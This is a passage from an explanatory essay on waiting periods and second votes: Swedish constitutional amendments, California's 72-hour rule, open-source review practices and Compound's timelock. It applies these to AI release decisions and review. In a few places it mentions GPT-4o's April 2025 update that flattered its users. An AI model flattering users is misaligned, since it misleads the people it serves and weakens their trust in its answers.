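More time can help if people have the facts in front of them. In *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (2012), groups of three chose between two hypothetical cholesterol drugs. Groups under low time pressure chose the better drug more often, particularly when they could keep their information sheets during the discussion. Groups did best when the sheets also marked which facts only one member had. But longer meetings don't reliably bring out more of these facts. A meta-analysis of 20 publications found that groups with less than 30 minutes to talk were less biased toward facts everyone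 already knew.

Discussion can also harden a group's initial opinion. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 people in Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs met in separate groups. After talking, both sides held more extreme views, and members of each group agreed with each other more. The study didn't vary the length of the discussion, so it doesn't show that a longer one would have strengthened these effects.

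This hardening isn't inevitable. *Deliberative Distortions* (2022) examined discussions at 21 Deliberative Polls, where a mixed sample of the public reads balanced briefing papers and talks with a moderator present. It found no strong or routine shift toward extremes. A launch team whose members spend ten days talking only to each other is closer to the Colorado groups, since they work on the same product and want it released.

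The decision to release GPT-4o's April 2025 update somewhat resembled a hidden profile, because the favorable user statistics were easy to share while only a few testers felt uneasy. Before a release meeting, a company could ask each reviewer to write down what they know that the others may not, and circulate the lists. This would take an afternoon and might help more than another week of discussion.

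### Reviewers with an AI's answer in front of them

People who review an AI's advice often accept it without much thought. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think first. Their 199 participants replaced an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one version, the advice appeared only after a 30-second wait. In another, participants made their own choice before seeing the advice and could then change it. In a third, they saw the advice only if they asked for it.

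Together, these three versions made people less likely to follow wrong advice than versions that showed the advice and an explanation immediately. The main comparison combines the three versions, so it is weaker evidence for the 30-second wait than for making people engage with the task. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that most reduced blind acceptance, so a company that chooses its review software by asking reviewers what they like may well choose software that does less to prevent it.

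Requiring people to record their own judgment first has a drawback too. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Writing down an answer first seems to have made the radiologists defend it. Those who did so were less likely to agree with the AI afterward, whether or not it was right, and less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with it.

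Better AI may make attentive review harder to sustain. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work about how they check its output. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey relies on self-reports and can't establish causation. Still, a reviewer who has read 50 accurate AI-written test summaries will probably read the next one faster.

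For a release decision, the safety lead could read a sample of the model's answers and write a provisional verdict before opening the summary. She could also write down what evidence would change her mind, so that the verdict is easier to give up. A second reviewer should look at any case where she and the summary disagree, even if she doesn't ask for a review.

### Whether waiting earns trust

A company that waits voluntarily may hope that regulators will restrict it less. Grossmann (2026), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, tested a simple version of this idea on 2,702 American adults. Each made rules for a stranger playing a game with 25 boxes, and could cap the number of boxes the stranger could open. Every opened box was worth $20, but one unknown box wiped out all the winnings. Some rule-makers knew that the stranger would decide on the spot, and others knew that the stranger would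 have a day to think first.

The rule-makers set an average cap of 17.4 boxes for a stranger who decided immediately and 17.7 for one who had waited. The study was large enough that a true difference of more than about one box is unlikely. Yet the rule-makers expected the wait to matter, predicting that an average person would open 12.2 boxes immediately and 11.1 after a day. A cap of 17 doesn't affect someone who opens 11 or 12 boxes, and Grossmann suggests that the rule-makers aimed it at a reckless few and expected the wait to correct smaller mistakes.

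Another group of rule-makers could impose the one-day wait themselves, and 39 percent did. They didn't relax the cap in return. When rule-makers could use both tools, 78 percent restricted the stranger in some way, compared with 68 percent when they could only set a cap. If legislators behave similarly, a waiting period for AI releases would be added to testing requirements and liability rules, and a developer who offers to wait may not get lighter rules elsewhere.

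The rule-makers' idea of a good decision was also debatable. On average they thought the stranger should open 9.6 boxes, but opening 12 or 13 gives the highest average winnings, about $125. The wait was expected to move the stranger toward the rule-makers' preference, a more cautious choice that earns slightly less on average.

Participants gave up nothing by combining rules, and each had only a small chance that their rules would apply to a real player. Regulators with limited budgets might be more willing to replace one rule with another. They might also relax a rule if a company could show what it had learned during the wait. Grossmann's rule-makers had little basis for trust because they knew only that time had passed.

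### From volunteers to companies

The workers who counted zeros benefited personally from choosing well. A safety lead who stops a launch protects users, but she may annoy her boss and lose her bonus. More time to think could make her more aware of a flaw in the system, or of how her boss would react.

Launch teams know that a mandatory wait is coming. In Grimm and Mengel's experiment, proposers knew that the responder would answer after the questionnaire, and their offers were somewhat lower than in the version without a delay, though the difference could be due to chance. Launch teams might submit weaker proposals if they learned that reviewers become more agreeable by day ten. Oechssler and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the delay secret, but a company can't do that with a standing rule.

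Participants in the waiting experiments mostly had nothing urgent to do, unlike a safety lead with other deadlines. The stakes were also far smaller than in a model release. People might think harder about a possible $2 billion loss even without a compulsory wait, so the wait might add less. The delays lasted from a second to a day, so a regulator can't use these experiments to judge whether 30 days is better than ten.

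A large AI company could test the effect of waiting periods on its own routine changes. It could randomly assign changes to same-day review or a three-day wait, plant harmless flaws in some, and record how many flaws reviewers catch and how long they spend looking. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50 to 70 percent, it would need roughly 90 planted flaws in each group. A company that adjusts its prompts and filters every day could plant that many within a year, but a team of five people probably couldn't.

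## Legislatures that must decide twice

The longest delay in those experiments was a day. Thomas Jefferson proposed a much longer one for legislation in a postscript to his letter to James Madison of December 20, 1787. Jefferson, then the American envoy in Paris, had read the proposed US Constitution, and he called the instability of American laws "really an immense evil". He wanted legislatures to write out the final text of a bill, wait twelve months and then vote on it without changing a word. Two-thirds of both houses could pass it sooner.

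Freezing the text lets everyone spend the year examining the exact bill that will come to a vote, which House members couldn't do with the 2009 climate bill. But legislators who find a mistake in month three can only pass the bill with the mistake or start again. To use Jefferson's emergency exception, legislators have to win over many more colleagues, but they don't have to show that there is an emergency, so a large enough majority could skip every wait.

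The US Constitution contains no such rule. Sweden has two that resemble it, and California has a version that lasts three days.

### Sweden's constitutional amendments

*The Instrument of Government* (1974), the main part of Sweden's constitution, lets the Riksdag (parliament) amend the constitution only by adopting the same wording twice, with a general election in between. The new Riksdag can adopt or reject the text but not change it (Riksdag, 2026). According to the Riksdag's *Vilande grundlagsändringar* (2026), the rule is meant to protect democracy by leaving time for reflection.

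At least nine months must pass between a proposal's submission to the Riksdag and the election, unless five-sixths of the Committee on the Constitution agree to an exception. The nine months start with the proposal, so the first vote can come much closer to the election. On May 20, 2026, less than four months before the September election, the Riksdag first approved a package that would create a constitutional right to abortion, let the state revoke the citizenship of some dual nationals, and allow limits on organizations involved in serious crime for profit. The second vote came 175 days after the first. The Riksdag's *En grundlagsskyddad aborträtt samt utökade möjligheter att begränsa föreningsfriheten* (2026) records 292 votes for the package and 51 against.

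The Left Party and the Greens cast the votes against. The Riksdag reported that they objected to parts of the package, particularly the citizenship rule, which they thought went too far. Because the text was frozen, they couldn't vote for the abortion right and against the rest. A freeze therefore gives whoever assembles the package some power over everyone who votes on it later.

Seven packages were awaiting their second vote after the 2026 election, and the new Riksdag had adopted at least four of them by mid-November. Johansson (2026) reports in *Ja till ändring av grundlagen* that every amendment on the agenda on November 11 passed. One of them lets the Riksdag give the government special powers in a peacetime crisis, which critics feared a future government could abuse.

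Legislatures may confirm so many proposals because parties plan for the second vote in advance, rather than because the vote is a rubber stamp. A party that needs a majority both before and after an election has good reason to find partners early, and may not bother with a proposal that would fail the second time. The second vote would then have most of its effect before the first takes place, so the share of proposals that pass it would be a poor measure of its usefulness.

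The election is also a weak test of any single amendment, because people vote for parties. A tenth of the members can request a referendum on election day, but a third must support the request. Voters can only block the amendment, and only if "no" votes outnumber "yes" votes and exceed half of all valid votes in the election. A minority's recent request for a referendum on one of the seven packages got 70 of the 117 votes it needed, according to the Riksdag.

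That package made the two-vote rule stricter. From April 2027, an amendment will need the support of half of all members in the first vote and two-thirds in the second. The first vote must normally come at least four months before the election, a deadline the abortion package would have missed by about a week. The Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026) shows that the stricter rule got at least 243 votes on November 4, so it would have met its own two-thirds requirement of 233.

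### Amendments that failed after the first vote

In 1994 the Riksdag gave its first approval to a constitutional amendment that would have banned the possession of sexual images of children from January 1999. Haglind (1994) explained that the second vote had to wait until after the election following the one in 1994. A narrower change, allowing the authorities to confiscate such images found during a criminal investigation, could take effect in January 1995.

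The 1994 text would have put the ban into the constitutional laws on press freedom and free expression. By 1998 the government instead proposed removing these images from the protection of those laws and leaving the whole subject to ordinary criminal law. The Riksdag's justice committee noted that people had disagreed about whether a ban on possession would work and what it would do to press freedom (Riksdag, 1998). Members of several parties wanted a broad exception for serious journalism and research, but the committee backed the government's narrow one.

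After the 1998 election, the new text came up for its final vote in the Riksdag's *Tryckfrihetsförordningens och yttrandefrihetsgrundlagens tillämpningsområden*. The Riksdag can't give first approval to an amendment that conflicts with a pending one unless it rejects the pending one, so it presumably rejected the 1994 text. The new law took effect in January 1999, the date planned for the 1994 text.

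Here the wait gave lawmakers time to replace a proposal with a more thorough one, but it also kept possession legal for more than four years after a majority had first voted to ban it. Starting confiscation early reduced that harm somewhat, much as a company might add a simple filter immediately while it works on a better safeguard.

Denmark had a more clear-cut defeat in 1939. Two successive parliaments, with an election between them, approved a new constitution that would have replaced the upper house. It also needed the support of 45 percent of all eligible voters in a referendum. About 92 percent of those who voted said yes, but too few people were interested enough to vote. The yes votes came from only 44.5 percent of the electorate, so the proposal failed. Not voting had the same effect as voting no, much as ignoring an email did for the consumers who had to confirm a gamble.

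### The data-retention bill

Sweden's other rule covers ordinary bills that limit certain rights, such as free expression and private communication. If ten of the Riksdag's 349 members ask for it, such a bill must wait at least twelve months after the first committee report on it reaches the chamber. The Riksdag can still immediately reject the bill, or adopt it with five-sixths of the votes cast. The rule exempts bills that extend existing laws by up to two years, and bills that concern only house searches or similar intrusions, prison sentences for particular acts, or some kinds of official secrecy.

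In March 2011 the Riksdag was due to vote on a bill that would make phone and internet companies keep records for the police of who had communicated with whom. A 2006 EU directive required such a law, and Sweden was already late. The bill's storage period of six months was the shortest the directive allowed, according to TechCentral.ie's *Swedish Parliament delays approval of data retention law*. According to *Traffic data retention decided in Parliament* (2012), from the trade association TechSverige, the parties in favor had put the bill off until after the 2010 election for tactical reasons.

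The Left Party and the Greens asked for the delay, and the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party, supported it. TechSverige's *IT&Telecom companies comment on Parliament's decision on the Data Retention Directive* (2011) reports that 281 members voted to adopt the bill and 62 voted to wait. Immediate adoption needed 286 of the 343 votes, so it failed by five. The Riksdag (2011) told the government that the bill would rest for at least twelve months from March 11.

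Maria Ferm of the Greens, an opponent of the bill, told the chamber that the government should use the year to seek a renegotiation of the directive, The Local reported. That September, Ferm, Eriksson and colleagues (2011) called on Sweden to work with other skeptical countries, and pointed out that Romania had declared the directive invalid. But the directive was still in force and unchanged when the Riksdag voted again on March 21, 2012. The bill passed, as TechSverige had expected. The vote count comes from *In Grand Deceivefest, Swedish Parliament Just Voted For Data Retention* (2012), a hostile blog post by the founder of Sweden's Pirate Party.

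| | March 2011 | March 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| For adopting the bill | 281 | 233 |
| Against, or for waiting | 62 | 41 |
| Neither | 6 | 75 |
| Support among those taking a side | 81.9% | 85.0% |

The second result would have cleared the five-sixths threshold that the first one missed. Members may not have changed their minds, because a simple majority was enough in 2012 and both sides had less reason to turn up. But there is no sign that the bill lost support during the year of debate.

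The Riksdag could not refuse the whole bill without breaking EU law, so the wait could hardly have changed the main decision. The parts Sweden had added by choice are a better test of the wait's effect. The Greens (Miljöpartiet) had complained from the start that the bill exceeded the directive's minimum requirements, and a year later it still did so on two points, one of which concerned a phone's location at the end of a call. The Riksdag could have removed both without risking a fine. Members may have considered this and decided against it, but on the available evidence, the second vote looks more like rubber-stamping than a fresh decision.

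The suspension added to a fine against Sweden and left the police without the records for another year. IAPP's *Riksdag delays data retention vote* (2011) mentioned a possible fine of several million kronor. In May 2013, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Sweden to pay €3 million, roughly 26 million kronor, for implementing the directive late. Only part of that was due to the suspension, since Sweden had missed the deadline well before 2011.

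In April 2014, the same court struck down the directive because it intruded too far on privacy, and in December 2016 it ruled against general data retention like Sweden's. The opponents had been right about the law, but the 2014 ruling that would have settled the argument came two years after the wait ended. The Irish lawsuit behind that ruling had begun in 2006, so a rule that made Sweden wait for the outcome would have avoided the mistake, but it would also have meant an open-ended delay and probably a larger fine.

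### California's 72 hours

CalMatters' *Proposition 54 last minute lawmaking* (2016) describes how California's legislature often wrote new bills in the last days of a session and passed them before the public could react. In November 2016, voters approved Proposition 54, which bars either house from passing a bill until its final version has been in print and online for 72 hours. An amendment restarts the 72-hour wait.

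The emergency exception is stricter than Jefferson's because even a large majority of legislators can't waive the wait on their own. The governor must have declared a state of emergency and must state in writing that the bill is needed too urgently to wait. Two-thirds of the house must then agree in a separate recorded vote, according to the text reprinted by the California Globe.

*What a difference three days makes*, in Fox and Hounds Daily, reported that in the first year lawmakers had three days to study bills that they might previously have seen only on the last night. At least one important bill failed to pass. Kevin de León, the state senate leader, blamed the rule for the failure of his plan to get all of California's electricity from renewable sources. He complained that it had "taken away a lot of the creativity" from last-second negotiations, according to *Prop. 54 Tames Wild Late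 Nights at the State Capitol*, a commentary in favor of the rule from the Pacific Research Institute, a think tank. The legislature passed a version of the plan the following year. It is hard to say whether another year of debate improved it.

Legislators soon disagreed about which votes the rule covered. On June 2, 2017, the deadline for bills to leave the house where they had started, the Assembly voted on nearly 90 bills, apparently without giving 72 hours' notice (R Street Institute, *Assembly speaker gives public the finger*). Mindy Romero, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, told CapRadio that supporters had meant the rule to cover votes at that stage as well as the final vote (*Experts say Prop 54 offered transparency but should apply to more votes*, 2017).

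A 2018 California bill to abolish cash bail raised the question of when a waiting period begins. Its supporters submitted what was practically a new text to the Assembly's clerk on Friday, August 17. The public couldn't read it until Monday, the day the Assembly passed it by 42 votes to 31. The sponsor maintained that the bill had met the 72-hour notice requirement. IVN's *CA Bail Reform Bill Stretches The 72-Hour Notice Law* rejects that argument as contrary to the spirit of the rule. If an AI company could start a waiting period by handing a model to its own safety team, outside testers might lose time to examine it in the same way.

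The rule has not stopped legislators from finishing bills late. Micheli (2024), in *Chart of 72-Hour Bills in the California Legislature*, notes that there is always a list of bills subject to the wait on the last day of a session. Nobody seems to have measured whether these bills are better than the last-minute bills of earlier years. A researcher could compare how often the legislature had to correct last-minute bills within two years of passing them, before and after 2016.

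### What a second vote adds

The bail law did eventually get a second decision, but from voters rather than legislators. Opponents collected enough signatures to put it on hold and force a referendum, and in November 2020 California's voters rejected it by about 56 percent to 44. The two houses of the legislature had each approved it once, over two days. The voters had two more years to hear the arguments.

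The value of a second vote depends on how likely it is to differ from the first. Let *a* be the chance that a group approves a proposal, and let *ρ* be the correlation between its two votes. If *ρ* is 0, the second vote is a fresh decision, and if it is 1, the group always repeats itself. The chance that the proposal passes both times is

P = a² + ρ·a·(1 − a)

Suppose, as an invented example, that each vote approves 30 percent of bad proposals and 95 percent of good ones.

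| Correlation between the votes | Bad proposals that pass twice | Good proposals that pass twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 93% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 95% |
| 1 | 30% | 95% |

A second vote stops more than two-thirds of the bad proposals that passed the first if it is independent of the first, but very few if it nearly always repeats it. New members reduce the correlation between the two votes most directly. The data-retention bill did not go before new members, because no election took place between March 2011 and March 2012. Sweden's constitutional amendments do have an election between the votes, although in the 2026 cases the new members confirmed their predecessors' decisions.

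Public notice can also make the second vote more independent of the first, because outsiders can give members reasons to change their votes. Before every election since 1976, the Riksdag has published a list of the amendments awaiting a second vote. Members who supported an amendment in May must be ready to defend it to voters in September. However, recording the first vote can make the second less independent if members don't want to admit they made a mistake.

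### Two votes at an AI company

OpenAI made something like two decisions about GPT-5.6, one before the limited preview and one before the general release. It had the same interest in selling the model both times, so the decisions were probably highly correlated. To get a fresh second decision, a company would need people who had no part in the first and whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, such as independent directors or an outside panel.

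Jefferson's rule of freezing the text between the two decisions would have caused trouble here, because OpenAI kept repairing the safeguards during that time. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to leave known flaws unfixed or restart the waiting period after every repair, in which case the wait might never have ended.

A workable compromise would freeze the model's weights and its powers, such as the tools it can use, but let the company strengthen safeguards during the wait. Changes to safeguards can have side effects, so somebody would have to rerun the main tests. The second group would get test results for the final version and a list of everything that had changed. If the company retrained the model or gave it a new tool, the waiting period would restart.

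Supermajority exceptions also suit AI companies poorly. In the Riksdag, 62 opponents were enough to prevent a quick vote because voters had elected parties that disagreed. Five executives who all want to launch can reach any threshold, including unanimity. California's exception is easier to adapt because it requires agreement from two separate institutions. An AI company could let its executives declare an emergency but give someone outside their control the power to keep the waiting period in place.

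Companies could also let a minority trigger the wait, as Sweden does. Most releases would go ahead on the normal schedule, but if, say, two of a company's twelve safety reviewers objected, the release would have to wait for a second decision. This would avoid delaying changes that worry nobody. It might have held back GPT-4o's flattering update in April 2025, if the uneasy testers had been willing to object by name. Reviewers may hesitate to do that because they depend on the company for their jobs, whereas Swedish opposition parties lose nothing by asking for a delay.

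The Swedish timetables are too long for individual models. An AI company could have replaced its flagship model more than once between the two votes on the abortion package. The timetables are better suited to a company's safety framework, which the company expects to keep for years and may be tempted to loosen just before a difficult launch. The board could approve and publish a looser rule at one annual review, but the rule would lapse unless the board confirmed the same wording a year later. If some directors had to leave the board between the votes, the second vote would include people who had not taken part in the first.

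## Waiting periods in small teams

A team of six can keep a waiting period if it is short and covers only some changes, even though the team can't hold an election between two votes and its safety reviewer may also be the only person who can repair the database. Several open-source software projects, which let anyone read their code and propose changes, have written short, limited waiting periods into their rules.

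### Minimum waits in open-source projects

Node.js is a program that runs JavaScript on servers. Contributors propose each change on a public page where others can read and discuss the new code. Node.js' *collaborator-guide.md* requires the change to pass automated tests and get approval from two of the project's trusted developers other than the author. They should also allow 48 hours for comments before merging the change into the main code. After seven days, one approval is enough.

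The seven-day rule lets a team wait seven days instead of getting a second reviewer. This would suit a team of three if someone uses the extra days to look at the change, since requiring two approvals in a team that size means everyone reads every change.

Node.js also has a fast track for small changes to documentation or tests, and for fixes to something a recent change broke. Two developers must agree to use it, and a single objection rules it out. The fast track shortens only the wait, so the change still needs its two approvals and its tests.

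Apache, a foundation that hosts many open-source projects, generally keeps votes open for at least 72 hours so that people can take part wherever they live. A release needs at least three votes in favor from the project's management committee, and more votes for than against. A team that shares an office could give everyone the same chance to vote in less time.

The programming language Rust has a ten-day "final comment period" for substantial changes. Before it starts, members of the responsible team have to sign off on the written proposal, which is when many of them first read it in full. The period itself is usually quiet, but occasionally somebody raises an important new argument, and the team cancels the period and returns to the design. As with Sweden's second votes, much of the benefit may come before the wait begins, because people prepare for it.

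| Decision | Minimum wait | Approval needed | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node.js, ordinary change | 48 hours | Two developers, or one after seven days | The change stays out |
| Node.js, new core module | One week | Two members of the steering committee | The module stays out |
| Apache, release | Usually 72 hours | Three votes in favor, and a majority | The release fails |
| Apache, informal decision | Usually 72 hours | None | The plan goes ahead |
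| Rust, substantial change | Ten days | Team members, before the wait starts | The decision stands |

Rust's language team is the closest of these to a small company in size, since it considers four to eight members ideal. The team's *Decision making* describes two routes. For an experiment or another decision that should be quick, one member can go ahead, and the others can raise concerns but not block the decision. Any member can move it to the slower route, which the team uses for promises to users and other commitments it doesn't want to reverse lightly.

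On the slower route, one person can block a decision. The Rust lang team's *FCP decisions*, revised in April 2026, sets out a way to keep a single member from holding up the team forever. Someone writes a response that summarizes the objection, lists any changes that would meet it, and explains why any part is left unmet. If the objector or another full member still wants to block that response, a second member has to agree. If the response changes the proposal, the ten days start again.

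### When silence counts as consent

Apache makes informal decisions by lazy consensus. Someone announces a plan by email and goes ahead if nobody objects within a set time, usually 72 hours. This saves a team a lot of time because people who agree don't have to reply. Lazy consensus is also common. *Extracting Rationale for Open Source Software Development Decisions*, a 2021 study of the Python language's email archives, lists the reasons developers gave for accepting or rejecting proposals. These include consensus for 57 decisions and lazy consensus for 43.

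If no one objects during the waiting period, the author cannot tell whether colleagues read the plan and liked it or were on holiday and never saw it. Suppose 5 percent of changes have a serious flaw, and anyone who reads a flawed change has a 50 percent chance of noticing the flaw. If five colleagues all read a change and none objects, the chance that it is flawed falls to about 0.2 percent, assuming they miss flaws independently. If each has only a 10 percent chance of reading it, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 3.9 percent.

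Apache limits lazy consensus, perhaps for this reason. Projects that require review before anyone adds code can't use it for code changes. In those projects, a vote in favor strongly implies that the voter has personally tested the change. Apache also lets people vote "+0", which roughly means they don't mind, so the author can tell indifference from absence.

A team's written rules may also differ from its practice. *A grounded theory of Community Package Maintenance Organizations* (2021) found that Vox Pupuli, a group that maintains shared software packages, had copied its passage on lazy consensus word for word from a template. It was unclear how often members followed it, or for which decisions.

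Nobody seems to have counted how often objections arrive during these waits, or how many of them lead to a better change. The closest evidence for code is Rust's description of a mostly quiet period. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026) provides a more distant comparison. It covers 198,275 votes in 4,003 Wikipedia elections between 2003 and 2013, in which editors voted publicly for about a week on who should become an administrator and gave short reasons. Later voters deferred more to others and offered less evidence.

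Some late voters may have added nothing because earlier voters had already made the good points. Whatever the reason, the number of approvals at the end of a week overstates how much checking took place. A small team would learn more from two colleagues who write down what they tested than from six who only approve.

### Outside approval and failed changes

Many companies send important changes for approval to a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee outside the team that wrote the code. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), from a research program on how organizations deliver software, surveyed almost 1,000 people about their practices and results. Those whose organizations required such approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that the approval led to fewer failed changes.

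The first finding partly follows from how DORA measures performance. DORA ranks organizations by how often they release software, how quickly a finished change reaches users, failures, and recovery times. Members of the lowest group typically took one to six months to get a change to users. An approval board adds to that time, so it would push an organization toward the lowest group even if it did no other harm. The finding about failed changes is more useful here because a board is meant to prevent failures.

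DORA's survey was still taken at only one time. DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample leans toward people already interested in its methods. Organizations in trouble may also have added approvals because of their failures, a habit that DORA itself describes. Only about 7 percent of respondents, or roughly 70 people, worked at organizations with fewer than 20 employees. DORA also asked who approves a change, not how long everyone must wait, and a colleague on the same team could approve a change after a two-day wait.

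DORA recommends having a teammate review each change and using automated tests to catch most errors. People who understood their organization's approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top-performing group, so a small team has some reason to keep its waiting-period rule short enough to remember.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), advisory boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards had never rejected one.

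A high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Only 1.6 percent of all changes caused an incident, and major changes were twice as likely to cause one as standard changes. Even a board with perfect foresight would therefore have approved well over 90 percent of major changes. A better test would be whether the few changes a board rejected or sent back were worse than the rest.

### Small changes and large bundles

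The FCA also found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had more successful changes than firms with long release cycles. Firms with modern systems and good tests can release more often, so release frequency may not fully explain the difference. But there are good reasons to expect small changes to be safer.

Suppose a team makes 20 changes in a week and each has a 2 percent chance of breaking something. If the team releases them together on Friday, there is a 33 percent chance that at least one is faulty. Releasing them one at a time doesn't change the expected number of faults, but it makes them easier to repair. When a single change breaks the product, everyone knows where to look, and undoing it removes nothing else. After the Friday release, the team may need five rounds of testing to find one faulty change by repeatedly halving the list, and if it can't wait that long, it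 has to undo all 20.

A reviewer can also hold a small change in mind. DORA's data supported its hypothesis that additional approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases with more failures. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns of a vicious cycle in which a company responds to failures by adding approvals, which lead to bigger releases that fail more.

Like the case for staged release, this argument fails for changes that nobody can undo, such as deleting customers' records. Small changes can also do harm in combination, as they did in the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, so a team that releases every change separately still has to test the whole product from time to time.

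### Two episodes at Compound

In most small teams, someone in a hurry can ignore the waiting period. Compound, a blockchain lending service, enforces its delay in code. Holders of its COMP tokens propose and vote on changes, and an approved change waits in a "timelock" before taking effect. According to Blockworks, Compound's developers wanted to prevent anyone from rushing malicious code through and to give up their own leading role in decisions.

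Proposal 62, which changed how Compound distributed COMP rewards to its users, passed by 729,781 votes to 0 and took effect on September 29, 2021. A bug in the new code let some users claim far too much. They soon took about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. Robert Leshner, the founder of the company that first developed Compound, said that nobody could switch off the payments. Any repair had to go through the same seven-day process.

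Leshner first estimated the maximum loss at 280,000 COMP, or about $80 million. The amount at risk later rose to 490,000 COMP, or about $150 million. CoinMarketCap's *Compound's $150M bug fixed but two day wait remains* reports that users had taken 354,000 COMP by October 3, which comes to roughly $108 million at the same price. ForkLog gives a lower figure of $82 million. The repair, Proposal 64, passed on October 7 by 1,037,107 votes to 0 and then had to wait two more days.

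The process failed to catch the bug in Proposal 62 and then delayed the repair, during which the number of lost tokens more than doubled. One benefit was that it left time to cancel an earlier stopgap, Proposal 63, which would have suspended the rewards altogether. Its proposer canceled it after the voting period because it would have broken other companies' software that relied on claiming COMP. An immediate pause would have caused the same trouble, but breaking some software for a few days might well have been better than losing another $50 million or so.

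In July 2024 the delay worked against a disputed payment. A group called the Golden Boys, led by a large investor known as Humpy, wanted Compound to put 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, into an investment scheme linked to the group. Token holders had already rejected two smaller requests. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reports that the group had bought enough tokens on the open market to help pass the third. It passed on Sunday, July 28, by 51.84 percent to 48.16.

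Compound was due to hand over the tokens on Tuesday, July 30. Bankless warned that the tokens would give the group almost complete control over later votes. In the two days before the planned handover, Compound's side offered Humpy a deal, open until the end of Monday, under which people who lock up their COMP would receive 30 percent of Compound's reserves. If Humpy refused, the Compound team planned to use its own shared controls to strip the group of its voting power. Humpy canceled the proposal, according to The Defiant's *Compound agrees to distribute 30% of reserves to COMP stakers*.

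Two days were enough because the opponents knew exactly what would happen on Tuesday and had a credible threat. In return, Humpy's side won a share of the reserves for token holders. Whether that was a good bargain is debatable, but without the delay the opponents would have had no chance to negotiate.

Both episodes support loosening limits slowly and tightening them immediately. For instance, a company whose AI agent can spend money could require two days' notice before raising the agent's spending limit, but let any employee cut it to zero without notice.

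### Four changes a day

A waiting period also creates a queue. If changes arrive at a steady rate, the average number waiting is

changes waiting = changes per day × days of waiting

A team that proposes four changes per working day and waits two working days before approving each one will have eight pending at any time. With a ten-day wait it will have 40. If AI coding tools let the same team propose 20 changes a day, a ten-day wait will leave 200 pending.

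The longer wait doesn't add reviews, because four changes still come in and four go out each day. But by the time a change has waited ten days, about 40 others have gone into the product since its author tested it, so somebody has to test it again. Authors also forget why they wrote a line the way they did, and a colleague looking for the one worrying change has to search through 40.

The easiest way for a team to shorten its list of waiting changes is to bundle them. If it combines every ten changes into one proposal, it has four items waiting instead of 40. But each proposal is ten times as much to read, and an objection to one change holds up the other nine.

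Reviewers will also skim. If two colleagues each spend half an hour on every change, four changes a day take four hours of the team's time, or 80 minutes per person in a team of three. When a deadline approaches, review time is the easiest to cut, because nobody can see whether a reviewer spent 30 minutes or 2 minutes on a change.

Engineers may also declare emergencies to avoid the waiting period. An engineer who has repaired an annoying fault won't want to leave users with it for ten more days. If a team makes twenty changes a week and treats a fifth of them as urgent, it will have four emergencies a week, and people will soon stop taking them seriously. DORA advises companies to make the ordinary process fast enough to use in an emergency, which removes much of the temptation to bypass it.

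### A rule for a team of six

A team can keep a ten-day wait for a few changes without delaying the rest, because the queue depends on how long each change waits. For example, a six-person company that runs a tutoring chatbot for schools could sort its changes by how hard they would be to undo.

| Kind of change | Example | Wait | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo within hours | New wording on a help page | None | One colleague |
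| Noticeable to users, but reversible | New instructions for the chatbot | Two working days | One colleague and a named objector |
| Hard or impossible to undo | Deleting old pupil records | Ten working days | Two colleagues and a named objector |

If 70 percent of the team's four daily changes fall in the first row, 25 percent in the second and 5 percent in the third, an average of four changes will be waiting at any time, two in each of the slower rows. A ten-day wait for all changes would raise that average to 40. Rollbacks and shutdowns would still not have to wait.

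An author in a hurry will be tempted to put a change in the first row, so any colleague should be able to move it to a slower one, as in Rust's language team. A change should also count as "easy to undo" only if the team has tried undoing one of that kind, since an untested rollback may fail when it's needed.

The named objector is a person chosen for each slower change to look for reasons not to make it. By the end of the wait, she must write either an objection or a short account of what she checked. If she writes nothing, the change doesn't go ahead. In this example, the company would need about six of these notes a week, or two hours' work at 20 minutes each.

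The objector can't be the person who wrote the change or one of those who approve it. This is manageable with six employees, though the job should rotate so that nobody becomes the colleague who always complains. A team of three is too small for the third row, which requires four people. It could borrow a reviewer from another small company and return the favor, and an outsider would also find it easier to object to the founder's ideas. Alternatively, the team could make do with one approval and an objector.

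Objections need limits too. Node.js requires a clear reason for an objection and lets colleagues dismiss it if the objector doesn't answer a request for clarification within seven days. The tutoring company could use a shorter limit, perhaps two days, because its staff see each other every morning.

In a real emergency, two people could skip the wait if both agreed. They would record the time, the reason and their names. Within two working days, a third person would review the change as if it were new and decide whether to keep it, undo it or send it through the ordinary wait. If nobody has done this by then, the whole team should get a reminder. The software shouldn't undo the change automatically, because the change might be the patch keeping an intruder out.

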